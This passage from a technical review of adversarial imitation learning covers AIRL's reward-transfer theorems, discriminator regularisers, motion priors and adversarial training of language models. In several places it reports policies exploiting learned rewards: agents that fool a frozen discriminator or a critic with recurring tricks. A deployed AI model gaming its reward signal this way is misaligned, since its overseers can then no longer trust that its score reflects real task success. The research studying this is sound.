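The network g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential function that captures the reward shaping. Because g takes only the state as input, it cannot assign different rewards to actions a and b in the same state. The network h has to represent any such difference, and the user can discard h after training.

Theorem 5.1 in the AIRL paper gives conditions under which a state-only reward is safe to transfer. It assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state and that the training environment satisfies a condition called decomposability. If the learned reward makes the expert's policy optimal in the training environment, it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

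The proof starts from the fact that the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Neither reward depends on the action, so this term can't either, and Fu and colleagues conclude that all the states reachable in one step from s have the same potential. The decomposability condition extends this to the whole environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states. The potential is therefore the same everywhere, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

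The alternating reward is possible in the three-state environment because that environment violates the condition. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but no state leads to both S and A. If the expert had been able to wait in S, S would have led to all three states, and the expert's choice not to wait would have ruled out the alternating reward. Fu and colleagues suggest adding such a self-transition to each state as one way to satisfy the condition.

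According to Theorem 5.2, a converse, a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. As written, this is too strong, because the reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state but, by Ng and colleagues' theorem, has the same optimal policy as r(s) under any dynamics. The proof uses the three-state example, where the reward depends on the action, and the conclusion holds for such rewards.

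A further theorem covers what AIRL itself learns. If the dynamics are also deterministic and training finds the optimal f, then g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant. At the optimum, f must equal the advantage, so for every possible step

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Decomposability allows the parts that depend on s and the parts that depend on s′ to be matched separately. The theorem assumes that training finds the optimal f, but the convergence results for adversarial training do not guarantee this for real networks.

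### Training new policies on the learned reward

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory in small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 otherwise. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but it learned a shaped reward when g could also depend on the action.

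The larger tests changed the environment after training. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by passing a wall on its left side during training and on its right side during the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and Fu and colleagues disabled and shortened its two front legs for the test. For AIRL and the whole-trajectory method, they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

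| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | states | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | not applicable | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | not applicable | −8.5 | 315.5 |

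In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With state-action rewards, the agent still headed down the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant scored 41% of what it scored with the true reward, but it was the only imitator that moved forward. Fu, Luo and Levine describe it as turning round and crawling backwards, which no demonstration had shown.

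These results support the restriction to states more directly than they support AIRL over GAIL. GAIL's entry comes from running its old policy in the new environment without further training, which shows that the policy doesn't transfer. Nobody in this experiment trained a new policy on GAIL's final discriminator, so the claim that its reward is useless rests on the argument about 0.5.

The state-only restriction is a disadvantage when the true reward depends on more than the state. On imitation benchmarks with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1840 on HalfCheetah with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1811. The drop on Ant was smaller, from 1239 to 1089. A state-only reward g(s) cannot represent preferences about the action itself, such as how much effort it takes. Making g depend on the action too brings back the entangled reward that failed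 in both transfer tests.

### Where the proofs fall short

AIRL's derivation has a problem when an action can lead to several states. D = 1/2 then requires f to equal log π_E(a|s) whichever state follows, but f contains γh(s′), which varies with the next state, so the network generally can't satisfy this. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but their recovery theorem doesn't cover this case.

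Theorem 5.1 allows random dynamics, but its proof has a gap in that case. Suppose every action in some state leads to "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and both lead back to that state. The two outcomes are linked, but the expert never chose between them, so its behaviour cannot show which it prefers. A learned reward could add 5 to heads and subtract 5 from tails without changing the expected return of any policy. That reward would then mislead an agent in a new environment that offers the choice.

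Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. The middle one of three states leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave the outer two. Decomposability holds, but they show that the potential need not be constant. They propose a different condition,

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another, I is the identity matrix, |S| is the number of states, and the rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows. The argument assumes γ is close to 1. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient.

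The three-state environment is a counterexample to the claim that the condition is sufficient. If the expert always chooses a, S leads to A, and both A and B lead to S, so P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires. The alternating reward still fits the expert perfectly, but it fails once the agent can wait. P averages over the expert's actions, whereas the evidence about a reward comes from comparing the consequences of different actions. The proof also sets the error in the reward to zero when solving its equations, although that error is the unknown.

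Zhang, Zhou and Zhou then argue that the condition nearly always holds in large environments. They draw the transition probabilities at random and prove that, as the number of states grows, all but one of the singular values of P − I approach 1. A matrix loses rank only when a singular value is zero. Simulations with 900 and 2500 states are consistent with this. They conclude that poor transfer is due to the reinforcement learning algorithm and not to AIRL's design.

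Since the condition is not sufficient, this conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. Random matrices are also a favourable case, because every state can lead to every other in one step, while an agent in a maze can only reach neighbouring points. The proof extends to a few obstacles, but in the paper's simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider. Transfer may still work in mazes, but only experiments can show that it does.

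### Good imitation does not guarantee a good reward

Both 2024 papers compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old behaviour from a replay buffer and adds an entropy bonus. The choice of algorithm made a large difference. On four ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO and reached a higher score, close to the expert's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also updated the policy several times per discriminator step to limit the discriminator's overfitting.

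The ranking reversed in the transfer tests. The researchers learned a state-only reward in one environment, froze it, and used it to train a new policy in another. Three tests used mazes with different walls, one reused the disabled ant, and one doubled the length of the ant's legs. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. When the reward was learned with PPO and the new policy was trained with SAC, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in all five tests, each with five runs. Using PPO for both stages worked well mainly on the simplest maze. A training run that imitates the expert better can therefore produce a less reusable reward.

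The explanation is less clear than the result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the recovered reward,

γα E[ log π*(a′|s′) ]

where α is the weight of the bonus, π* is the optimal policy in the training environment and a′ is the next action. The term depends on that policy, and so on the old dynamics. They argue that PPO avoids it because PPO has no entropy bonus. But AIRL's log-odds reward already contains −log π, so PPO receives an entropy bonus too. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou offer a different reason, which is that learning from old behaviour requires reweighting the samples, and the weights add noise. SAC normally leaves the samples unweighted, so this account doesn't fit well either.

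A frozen reward also has to guide a new policy through mistakes that the old policy stopped making long ago. For a discriminator without the split into g and h, the best f while training is still under way is

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log[ ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) ]

where ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) are the state's weights in the two occupancy measures. If the policy visits a state ten times as often as the expert, f is lower there by 2.3. As the policy learns to avoid the state, the penalty fades, and where neither of them goes, the data don't determine f at all. A new policy starts in just such states. Fu and colleagues report that a reward can "forget" the signal it gave to earlier policies and that final rewards are hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

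Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether successful transfer depended on exactly when they stopped training the reward. They froze the reward at six points in the last million training steps, between 4 and 5 million in the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant, and trained new policies on each version. The policies consistently performed well, so small differences in stopping time seem not to matter late in training. But all six points came after the researchers judged the reward to be fully learned, and the ant's reward was still changing at 4 million steps, so the test doesn't show how a reward frozen much earlier would perform.

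## Which changes make the loop reliable, and can the adversary be removed?

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep a discriminator from saturating, memorising its demonstrations or making the policy cycle. Most make the discriminator less sharp or slow its learning. From 2019 onwards, several groups instead removed it and computed the reward another way. In 2025, one such method matched adversarial training on a broad set of simulated human motions.

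### Making the discriminator less sharp

Suppose every example is a single number, with all the expert's examples at 0 and all the policy's at 1. An unrestricted discriminator can output D = 1 at 0, D = 0 at 1, and any value at the points between them. A policy that moves its examples from 1 to 0.9 may therefore receive no more reward than before.

The table lists the main remedies. In it, f is the discriminator's raw output (the log-odds of D), x_E is an expert example, x_π is a policy example and ε is a random number between 0 and 1.

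| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Adds λ(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)² to the loss, where x̂ = εx_E + (1 − ε)x_π | An extra differentiation in every update |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value | Limits the slope everywhere, even where a sharp distinction would help |
| Mixup | Trains on the blend x̂, with ε as its label | A blend of two states may be physically impossible |
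| Variational bottleneck | Compresses x into a random code with distribution q_x, and adds β(KL(q_x ‖ r) − I_c) to the loss | An extra network, and a limit I_c to choose |
| Ensemble | Uses the mean or minimum of the rewards from N discriminators | N times the computation |
| Replay | Draws x_π from earlier policies as well as the current one | The reward describes a mixture of policies |
| Update ratio | Takes n discriminator steps per policy step | Too few leave the reward out of date, and too many can saturate it |

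Spectral normalisation is the most direct method. With common activation functions, it keeps the difference in f between any two inputs from exceeding the distance between them. In the example, the best discriminator then has f = 0.5 at the expert's point and −0.5 at the policy's, so D is 0.62 and 0.38. Between the two points f must change linearly, so every move towards the expert raises the reward. A gradient penalty with k = 1 encourages the same slope without enforcing it, while k = 0 favours a flat output. Mixup gives a point at x the label 1 − x, so the best D also falls steadily from the expert's point to the policy's.

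The same limit can hide small differences that matter. If the policy's failures are only 0.01 from the expert's successes, spectral normalisation leaves D at 0.501 and 0.499. The limit also depends on the units of the inputs, so rescaling a joint angle changes how strict it is.

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues introduced the variational bottleneck in 2018. The term KL(q_x ‖ r) measures how far the code for x departs from a fixed reference distribution r. Training raises the weight β on this term whenever its average exceeds I_c, which pushes the discriminator to discard detail. However, an irrelevant cue can survive if it separates the two sources perfectly, because encoding it takes only about one bit.

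The bottleneck's effect depends heavily on the task. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran it and plain GAIL as baselines on six tasks, with four runs each. The bottleneck had a higher success rate than plain GAIL at picking up a block (85% against 28%) and at steering a four-legged body to a goal (77% against 65%). It had a lower success rate at rotating a cube in a robot hand (57% against 93%) and a lower return on Walker (1157 against 1698).

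The case for ensembles is weaker. Discriminators trained on the same demonstrations can all rely on the same irrelevant cue, and in Xu and Denil's lifting experiment, taking the lowest score from several frozen reward models did not stop the policy from exploiting them.

### Does the reward have to be smooth?

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) argues that versions of GAIL that learn from a replay buffer need a Lipschitz-continuous reward, meaning one that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. In the paper's ablations, a gradient penalty did better than the other regularisers, and a discriminator with no such restriction did worst. The paper concludes that, on affordable hardware, the method learns nothing without this limit. How consistently the reward stayed within the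 limit also strongly predicted how well the agent imitated.

Their explanation concerns the value network, which has to learn the sum of all later rewards. Take two starting points a small distance apart, and suppose that each step multiplies the distance by C. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two values differ, per unit of initial distance, by at most

L · [ 1 + γC + (γC)² + … ] = L / (1 − γC)

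With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the value can be a hundred times as steep as the reward. Once γC reaches 1, the sum has no finite limit. Blondé and colleagues call this build-up "compounding variations". A gradient penalty reduces L, but C depends on the physics and the policy, so a smooth reward does not guarantee a smooth value.

### A sweep of half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a much larger study, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the claim of necessity along with most of the other remedies. They built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of regularising the discriminator, and used it to train over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five of the tasks used simulated bodies such as Hopper and Humanoid, and five used a simulated hand that had to turn a pen, open a door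 or hammer a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

A first sweep drew random values for 57 settings for each of more than 120,000 agents. After the clearly bad values were discarded, a second sweep covered 43 settings with more than 250,000 agents. Each option was judged by the 95th percentile of the scores of agents that used it, which is roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. The score averages performance over the whole run, so it favours options that help agents learn quickly and are easy to tune.

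Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were level with each other, slightly behind it. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen anyone use them in adversarial imitation. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Both had to be strong. The best dropout rates were 50% for the inputs and 75% for the hidden units, and the best decay coefficient was 10, far above its usual values.

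Agents did very well on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant without any explicit regulariser. Blondé and colleagues had used the same four bodies, so their condition is not necessary in general. In a later revision, they reply that dropout and weight decay also limit the slope, though indirectly. This explains why those two methods succeeded, but not why the runs without any regulariser did.

The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the discriminator did best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, moves each weight by about the learning rate per update, so at 10⁻⁶ a weight needs around 100,000 updates to move by 0.1. Orsini and colleagues suspect that learning this slowly is itself a form of regularisation. The result also fits the earlier account of the loop, in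 which a discriminator that reacts too strongly makes the policy overshoot.

The number of updates mattered less than their size. Most runs gave the discriminator and the policy the same number of batches, and doubling the discriminator's batches helped slightly on the hand tasks. Replay worked best when the policy's examples came from as long a history as possible.

Ho and Ermon had expected GAIL to learn much faster when it started from a cloned policy, but the sweep found very little overall gain. The cloned policy usually deteriorated soon after training began, because the discriminator and value network that guided it still had random weights. Orsini and colleagues also confirmed that some of GAIL's success comes from the sign of its reward. On the five tasks where good behaviour prolongs the episode, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards, but adding absorbing states removed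 this advantage.

Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt. On Ant, for example, it changed which regularisers worked well, probably because limits on the slope depend on the units of the inputs. Experiments that vary one remedy and hold the rest fixed can therefore be misleading.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

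Most imitation experiments use a trained agent as the expert. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues also had recordings of people controlling the robot hand, and several of the best design choices were different with those recordings.

| Choice | Trained agent as expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Best discriminator input | Usually states and actions | States without actions |
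| Benefit from regularisation | Smaller | Larger |
| Discriminator network | Size matters little unless very small | Smaller networks and lower learning rates do better |

With human recordings, the best regulariser was Xu and Denil's loss, which treats the policy's behaviour as a mixture of successes and failures. Human recordings may be easier to memorise because they contain more personal quirks. For instance, a person may pause to think before acting, so the most frequent action in that state is to do nothing.

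The people could also end a recording when they considered the task finished, whereas the agent always had to act for 200 steps. Some recordings were longer than that, so the agent may have been unable to match the human distribution exactly. This could be one reason the best reward changed. The log-odds reward corresponds to a KL divergence, which is infinite if the agent visits any state the expert never visits, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind −log(1 − D) is bounded.

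Two tasks are too few for a general rule about rewards, and some of the hammer recordings were probably failures. But the results show that a method tuned on a trained agent's behaviour may do poorly on human demonstrations. The same caution applies to later work, since Wan and colleagues still used trained agents as experts in 2025.

### Motion priors

Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which Peng, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, is probably the best evidence that engineers can make the loop reliable. It combines a discriminator's reward for natural movement with a reward for a task, such as reaching a target. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave each reward a weight of one half in its experiments.

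AMP policies learned twelve styles of walking, such as "zombie" and "high knees", while moving to a target. A separate classifier recognised the intended style 96% of the time. On six short clips, including a cartwheel and a backflip, AMP's average position error was 4.6 centimetres, measured after aligning the timing of the policy's motion with the clip's. Escontrela and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a real four-legged robot.

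*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current public code for these systems protects the basic loop with replay, a gradient penalty and a cap on the reward. The discriminator receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet relative to the body, so it cannot use the character's irrelevant location in the room as a cue. The task reward does not depend on the discriminator, so that part of the total reward stays fixed as the discriminator changes.

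Where episodes start can matter as much as any of these. Motion-imitation systems often start training episodes from poses in the recordings, so that policy and expert overlap from the beginning. Zou and colleagues used AMP to train a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk with and without these starting poses. With them, the robot walked at 0.48 metres a second after 50 million training steps. From a fixed standing pose, it never fell but did not walk. The comparison used one recording and one training run for each setting.

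AMP also performed poorly when the task required motions missing from the recordings. Mu and colleagues gave it recordings of running and the task of dodging balls launched at 20 to 25 metres a second. It scored 0.23 out of 1, slightly below the 0.28 of an agent with only the task reward. On a steering task with the same recordings, AMP scored 0.63 and the task-only agent scored 0.90. The discriminator can therefore make behaviour more natural but considerably reduce task performance.

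### Early rewards without a trained discriminator

SQIL, from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), puts the demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour in one replay buffer. Every expert step earns 1 and every agent step earns 0. This is the reward that Żołna and colleagues used to imitate a perfect discriminator. It involves no second network, yet it still changes with the policy. If half of each training batch comes from the expert, a given state-action pair earns on average

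p_E / (p_E + p_π)

which is also the output of the best discriminator. SQIL thus removes the difficulty of training a discriminator, but the target still moves, and the agent's successes still count as zeros.

Random Expert Distillation (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) does produce a fixed reward. It starts with a network g whose weights are random and never change, and trains a second network h to predict g's output on the demonstrations. The reward is

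exp( −σ ‖h(s, a) − g(s, a)‖² )

The reward is high where h predicts well, which should be near the expert's data. The method can fail if h also predicts well elsewhere. It also ignores how often the expert takes each action, so with accurate predictions A and B would both earn close to the full reward in the two-action example, and the policy would have no reason to prefer the 80:20 mixture.

Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2021) directly measures the distance between the agent's behavior and the expert's. It matches each step of an episode to the nearest expert steps that earlier steps have not used up, and gives more reward for closer matches. Once an agent has used up the expert's standing poses, it gets less reward for standing longer. The rule stays the same throughout training, although the reward for a step depends on earlier steps in the episode.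 The method's weakness is that the designer has to choose a distance measure under which nearby states are similar for the task, which may be possible with joint angles but usually isn't with raw pixels.

IQ-Learn (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) removes the contest by changing what the network represents. For an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, the values Q determine both the policy and a reward,

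r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The algorithm can therefore search for a single function Q that explains the demonstrations, instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. With continuous actions, it still needs a policy network to find the actions with high Q. The recovered reward has the ambiguity described earlier, so a stable search does not make it safe to reuse.

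### Freezing the reward

The simplest way to end co-training would be to keep the last discriminator and use it to train a new policy. Fu, Luo and Levine argued that this would fail for GAIL but did not try it. Mu and colleagues trained a policy and discriminator together with AMP, then froze the discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. They compared the result with their own method, Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), which replaces the discriminator with a frozen generative model.

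| Test | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style recognised, 12 styles | 96.2% | 20.5% | 96.2% |
| Task return in those styles | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| Position error, six clips | 4.6 cm | 24.6 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Steering | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Target location | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodgeball | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Target speed | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

The frozen discriminator did badly almost everywhere. Its accuracy fell as the new policy trained, meaning it increasingly mistook the policy's unnatural motions for recorded ones. A discriminator learns to separate the expert from the policies it was trained against, so a new policy can pass as the expert by behaving in ways the discriminator never learned to reject.

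SMP learns only what the recordings look like, so it needs no examples from any policy. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Training adds random noise ε to a recorded clip x,

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

and teaches the network to predict ε. Here a lies between 0 and 1, and a small a means heavy noise. To score a clip from the policy, SMP adds noise in the same way and measures the prediction error. The reward is exp(−w · error), with the error averaged over three noise levels.

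A one-number example shows why SMP uses several noise levels. If all the recordings equal 0, the best predictor's squared error for a policy that outputs x is x² · a/(1 − a). Take x = 3 and w = 1. Under heavy noise, with a = 0.1, the reward is 0.37 and rises as x approaches 0. Under light noise, with a = 0.9, the reward is practically zero, and small improvements barely change it. At x = 0.1, light noise is more useful because its reward is 0.91, which leaves more room to improve than the 0.999 under heavy noise. The reward always favours moving x towards 0, and the reward function does not change with the policy, so the circling in the one-number game cannot occur.

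In practice the reward is not entirely fixed. SMP divides the error at each noise level by that error's running average, so the reward's scale can drift during training even though the network's weights stay the same.

Unlike a moving discriminator, a frozen model also does not lower the reward for an action that the policy overuses. In the two-action example, a policy without an entropy bonus may therefore choose A every time. This makes SMP better suited to producing natural-looking movement than to reproducing the full variety of an expert's behaviour.

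The averages also hide differences between motions. AMP was more accurate on the backflip and spin kick, while SMP was more accurate on running. AMP reproduced the "skip" style 99% of the time and SMP only 65%, but for a style with the hands between the legs, SMP succeeded 98% of the time and AMP 69%. Training one SMP policy took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for AMP, because SMP's model covered 100 styles and was much larger. SMP saves effort mainly because training a new policy requires neither a new reward model nor the original recordings.

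SMP did better against AMP than the method of Diwan and colleagues did, which also relied on a frozen generative model. Policies trained with SMP in simulation also worked on a real G1 robot for steering, recovering from falls and a spin kick. Later work has kept the generative model frozen. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds an adapter that adjusts the model's predictions to the context, and *ExpertGen* (2026) uses SMP, applied to sequences of robot actions, as a baseline.

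### Generative models that keep training

A generative model does not have to stay frozen. Wan and colleagues built an adversarial discriminator from a flow model, which learns to carry random noise to data along smooth paths. One network learns both the expert's data and the agent's, with a switch that selects between them. Its prediction error then serves as a distance from each set, and the log-odds reward becomes

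r(s, a) = distance from the agent's data − distance from the expert's data

The method, FM-IRL, retrains this network in every round and also penalises the policy for departing from actions the flow model generates. The first four rows of the table show success rates and the last two show returns. DRAIL, from 2024, is another adversarial method and uses a discriminator based on a diffusion model.

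| Task | GAIL | DRAIL | Cloning with a flow model | FM-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant to a goal | 65% | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Maze | 69% | 78% | 54% | 87% |
| Rotate a cube | 93% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| Pick up a block | 28% | 71% | 55% | 100% |
| Hopper | 2922 | 3183 | 1950 | 3359 |
| Walker | 1698 | 3123 | 2385 | 4164 |

FM-IRL did best on every task except the first, where cloning did equally well because the demonstrations covered the whole route. Some of its advantage comes from the penalty on the policy, since removing the penalty worsened results on picking up the block. The penalty may also explain why FM-IRL did well on Hopper with a log-odds reward, while AIRL scored only 8 there. When the walking demonstrations were very poor, with an average return of 265, FM-IRL scored lower than cloning with a flow model (99 against 218), but it scored higher (2093 against 1342) when they averaged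 1966.

Zou and colleagues also use flow matching and update the reward in every round, but without a contest between classifier and policy. Their method pairs the policy's recent movements with recorded ones, keeping the total distance between them small. A network then learns a score that rises along the paths from the policy's movements to the recorded ones. The network trains for 128 steps on each new batch of behaviour before the policy updates.

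Their simulated G1 walked at 0.73 metres a second from recorded starting poses, compared with 0.48 for AMP. It reached 0.34 from the fixed standing pose, where AMP stood still, but fell in 129 of 1,024 trials. Training on the paths helped mainly in this harder case. With both the paths and the supervision of the score's slope removed, the robot walked slightly faster from recorded poses, at 0.78, but reached only 0.05 from the standing pose.

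A simpler reward without an adversary failed in both settings. It rewarded the robot for staying close to the average of the recorded movements that matched the policy's current one. In a walk, the left leg swings forward at some moments and backward at others, so averaging removed about 87% to 90% of the legs' speed, and the robot learned to stand almost still. Zou and colleagues used one recording and one training run per method here too, and they caution that discriminator saturation may not be the only reason AMP failed.

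## Can a discriminator trained on reference answers teach a language model?

Researchers tried adversarial training on text soon after it worked on images. SeqGAN, from 2017, treated a text generator as a policy whose actions are words. After ordinary training on human text, the generator learned by trial and error from a discriminator's score for each finished sentence. In 2018 Shi and colleagues recast the task as inverse reinforcement learning and added an entropy term to keep the output varied. TextGAIL, from 2021, applied the GAIL recipe to pretrained language models. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe TextGAIL as structurally similar to their own method, though TextGAIL also trained the generator directly on the experts' text.

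### Why likelihood training was hard to beat

The rival method was behavioural cloning, which for text means raising the likelihood of each next word in the reference set. *Language GANs Falling Short*, from 2018, compared the two while varying the sampling temperature, a setting that trades output variety against quality. At equal variety, likelihood training produced better text. This is not very surprising, because likelihood training gives the model a target for every word and has a fixed objective, whereas a discriminator gives one number for a whole sentence and keeps changing. Compounding errors, the usual argument against cloning, are also less severe when actions are discrete.

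Reasoning models changed the comparison. Such a model writes a reasoning trace z before its answer a, but most reference sets contain only answers. As Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out, the likelihood of an answer to question q is then

π(a|q) = Σ π(a, z|q), summed over every possible trace z

and this sum is far too large to compute. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for likelihood training at this stage, can still teach the model to produce the answers without any reasoning. An adversarial method needs no reference traces, because the policy can write its own and earn a reward for the answer they lead to.

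The loops of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in the discriminator's input, which can be a pair of answers, a full reasoning trace, a few measured properties, or a single answer.

### Two answers side by side

Cai and colleagues first show that an adversarial loop can itself raise the likelihood of the reference answers. Suppose a policy maximises a reward r minus β times its KL divergence from a starting model π₀. The best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a|q) · e^(r/β). The gradient of the references' log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is then

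(1/β) · ( E_reference[∇r] − E_policy[∇r] )

Raising the reward r on the reference answers and lowering it on the policy's answers therefore makes the reference answers more likely. The derivation assumes the policy is already optimal for the current reward, but the algorithm takes only one policy step per round.

Their method, RARO, replaces the usual discriminator with a critic that reads a question with two answers, one from the reference set and one from the policy. The critic reasons about them, then picks the one it thinks is the reference or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller amount for a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and τ for a tie. At τ = 0.55, one of the values tested, the critic does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers has to guess, so the policy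 trains on random rewards of 0 or 1. The tie option has a similar role to the C-GAIL penalty, which pulls an uncertain discriminator towards 1/2.

In RARO, one model serves as both policy and critic. On Countdown, where the task is to combine four integers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% accuracy with RARO, 40.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% with a verifiable reward. On DeepMath, which contains general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO, 42.3% with supervised fine-tuning and 66.2% with a verifiable reward. Poetry has no verifier, so GPT-5 compared the models' poems with the human ones. RARO's poems won 25.0% of these comparisons, and those from supervised fine-tuning won 5.9%.

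Cai and colleagues found that the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, so they drew half of the critic's examples from a replay buffer of all past answers. Without the buffer, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. They call every component essential, but the drops from removing the tie option (2.7 points) and using separate models (1.9 points) could both be chance, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of 1.9 points. On poetry, the rewards trended upward but still oscillated during training.

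### Reasoning traces with corrected labels

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use expert traces as well as answers. Traces have a recognisable style, so a discriminator trained only to identify who wrote them could ignore whether the reasoning works. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore labels a trace from the policy as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's and negative if it differs. They also insert errors into expert traces and use these as negatives.

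This also deals with GAIL's false negatives. But on a task with one right answer, checking whether an answer agrees with the expert's also checks whether it is correct. R-AIRL's discriminator is therefore partly a judge trained on correctness labels, and its output need not drift to 1/2 as the policy improves.

An ablation on grade-school mathematics problems shows how much the labels matter. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 56% of the problems with answer agreement and 31% without it. The reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18 without agreement, 0.47 with it, and 0.54 once the inserted errors were added. The full set of changes cut the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

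R-AIRL uses AIRL's log-odds reward and three stabilisers familiar from work on control. The discriminator takes three steps for every policy step and samples from the 50 most recent batches, and its rewards are clipped to a fixed range. Clipping made little difference, as accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% across six ranges, including no limit, with no clear pattern.

How often the discriminator gave a score mattered more. On the same mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% with one score at the end of each trace and 38.4% with a score for every token (a word or word fragment). Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. As with the Klask agent, they also found runs in which the reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting gain in correct answers.

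Across three datasets and three models, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases when its best scoring frequency was chosen for each. It did worse than training with a verifiable reward in all nine, though the gap was often smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

### Eight named properties

A discriminator can use only the information in its input. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts that input more than the other groups' work does, reducing each response to eight numbers. These cover its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The paper's method, PARED, fits a logistic classifier to these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and uses log D as the reward. Anyone can then see which properties raise the reward.

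They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer adults and children differently, using 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. A separate language model compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. Excluding ties, the trained model won 79.0% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 72.1% after PARED alone, and 85.8% (95% interval 83.0 to 88.2) after supervised fine-tuning followed by PARED.

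Directly maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning reached only 73.8%, so learning how much of each property the demonstrations contain seems to have helped. With a different base model, however, direct maximisation did better, reaching 75.9% compared with 61.8%.

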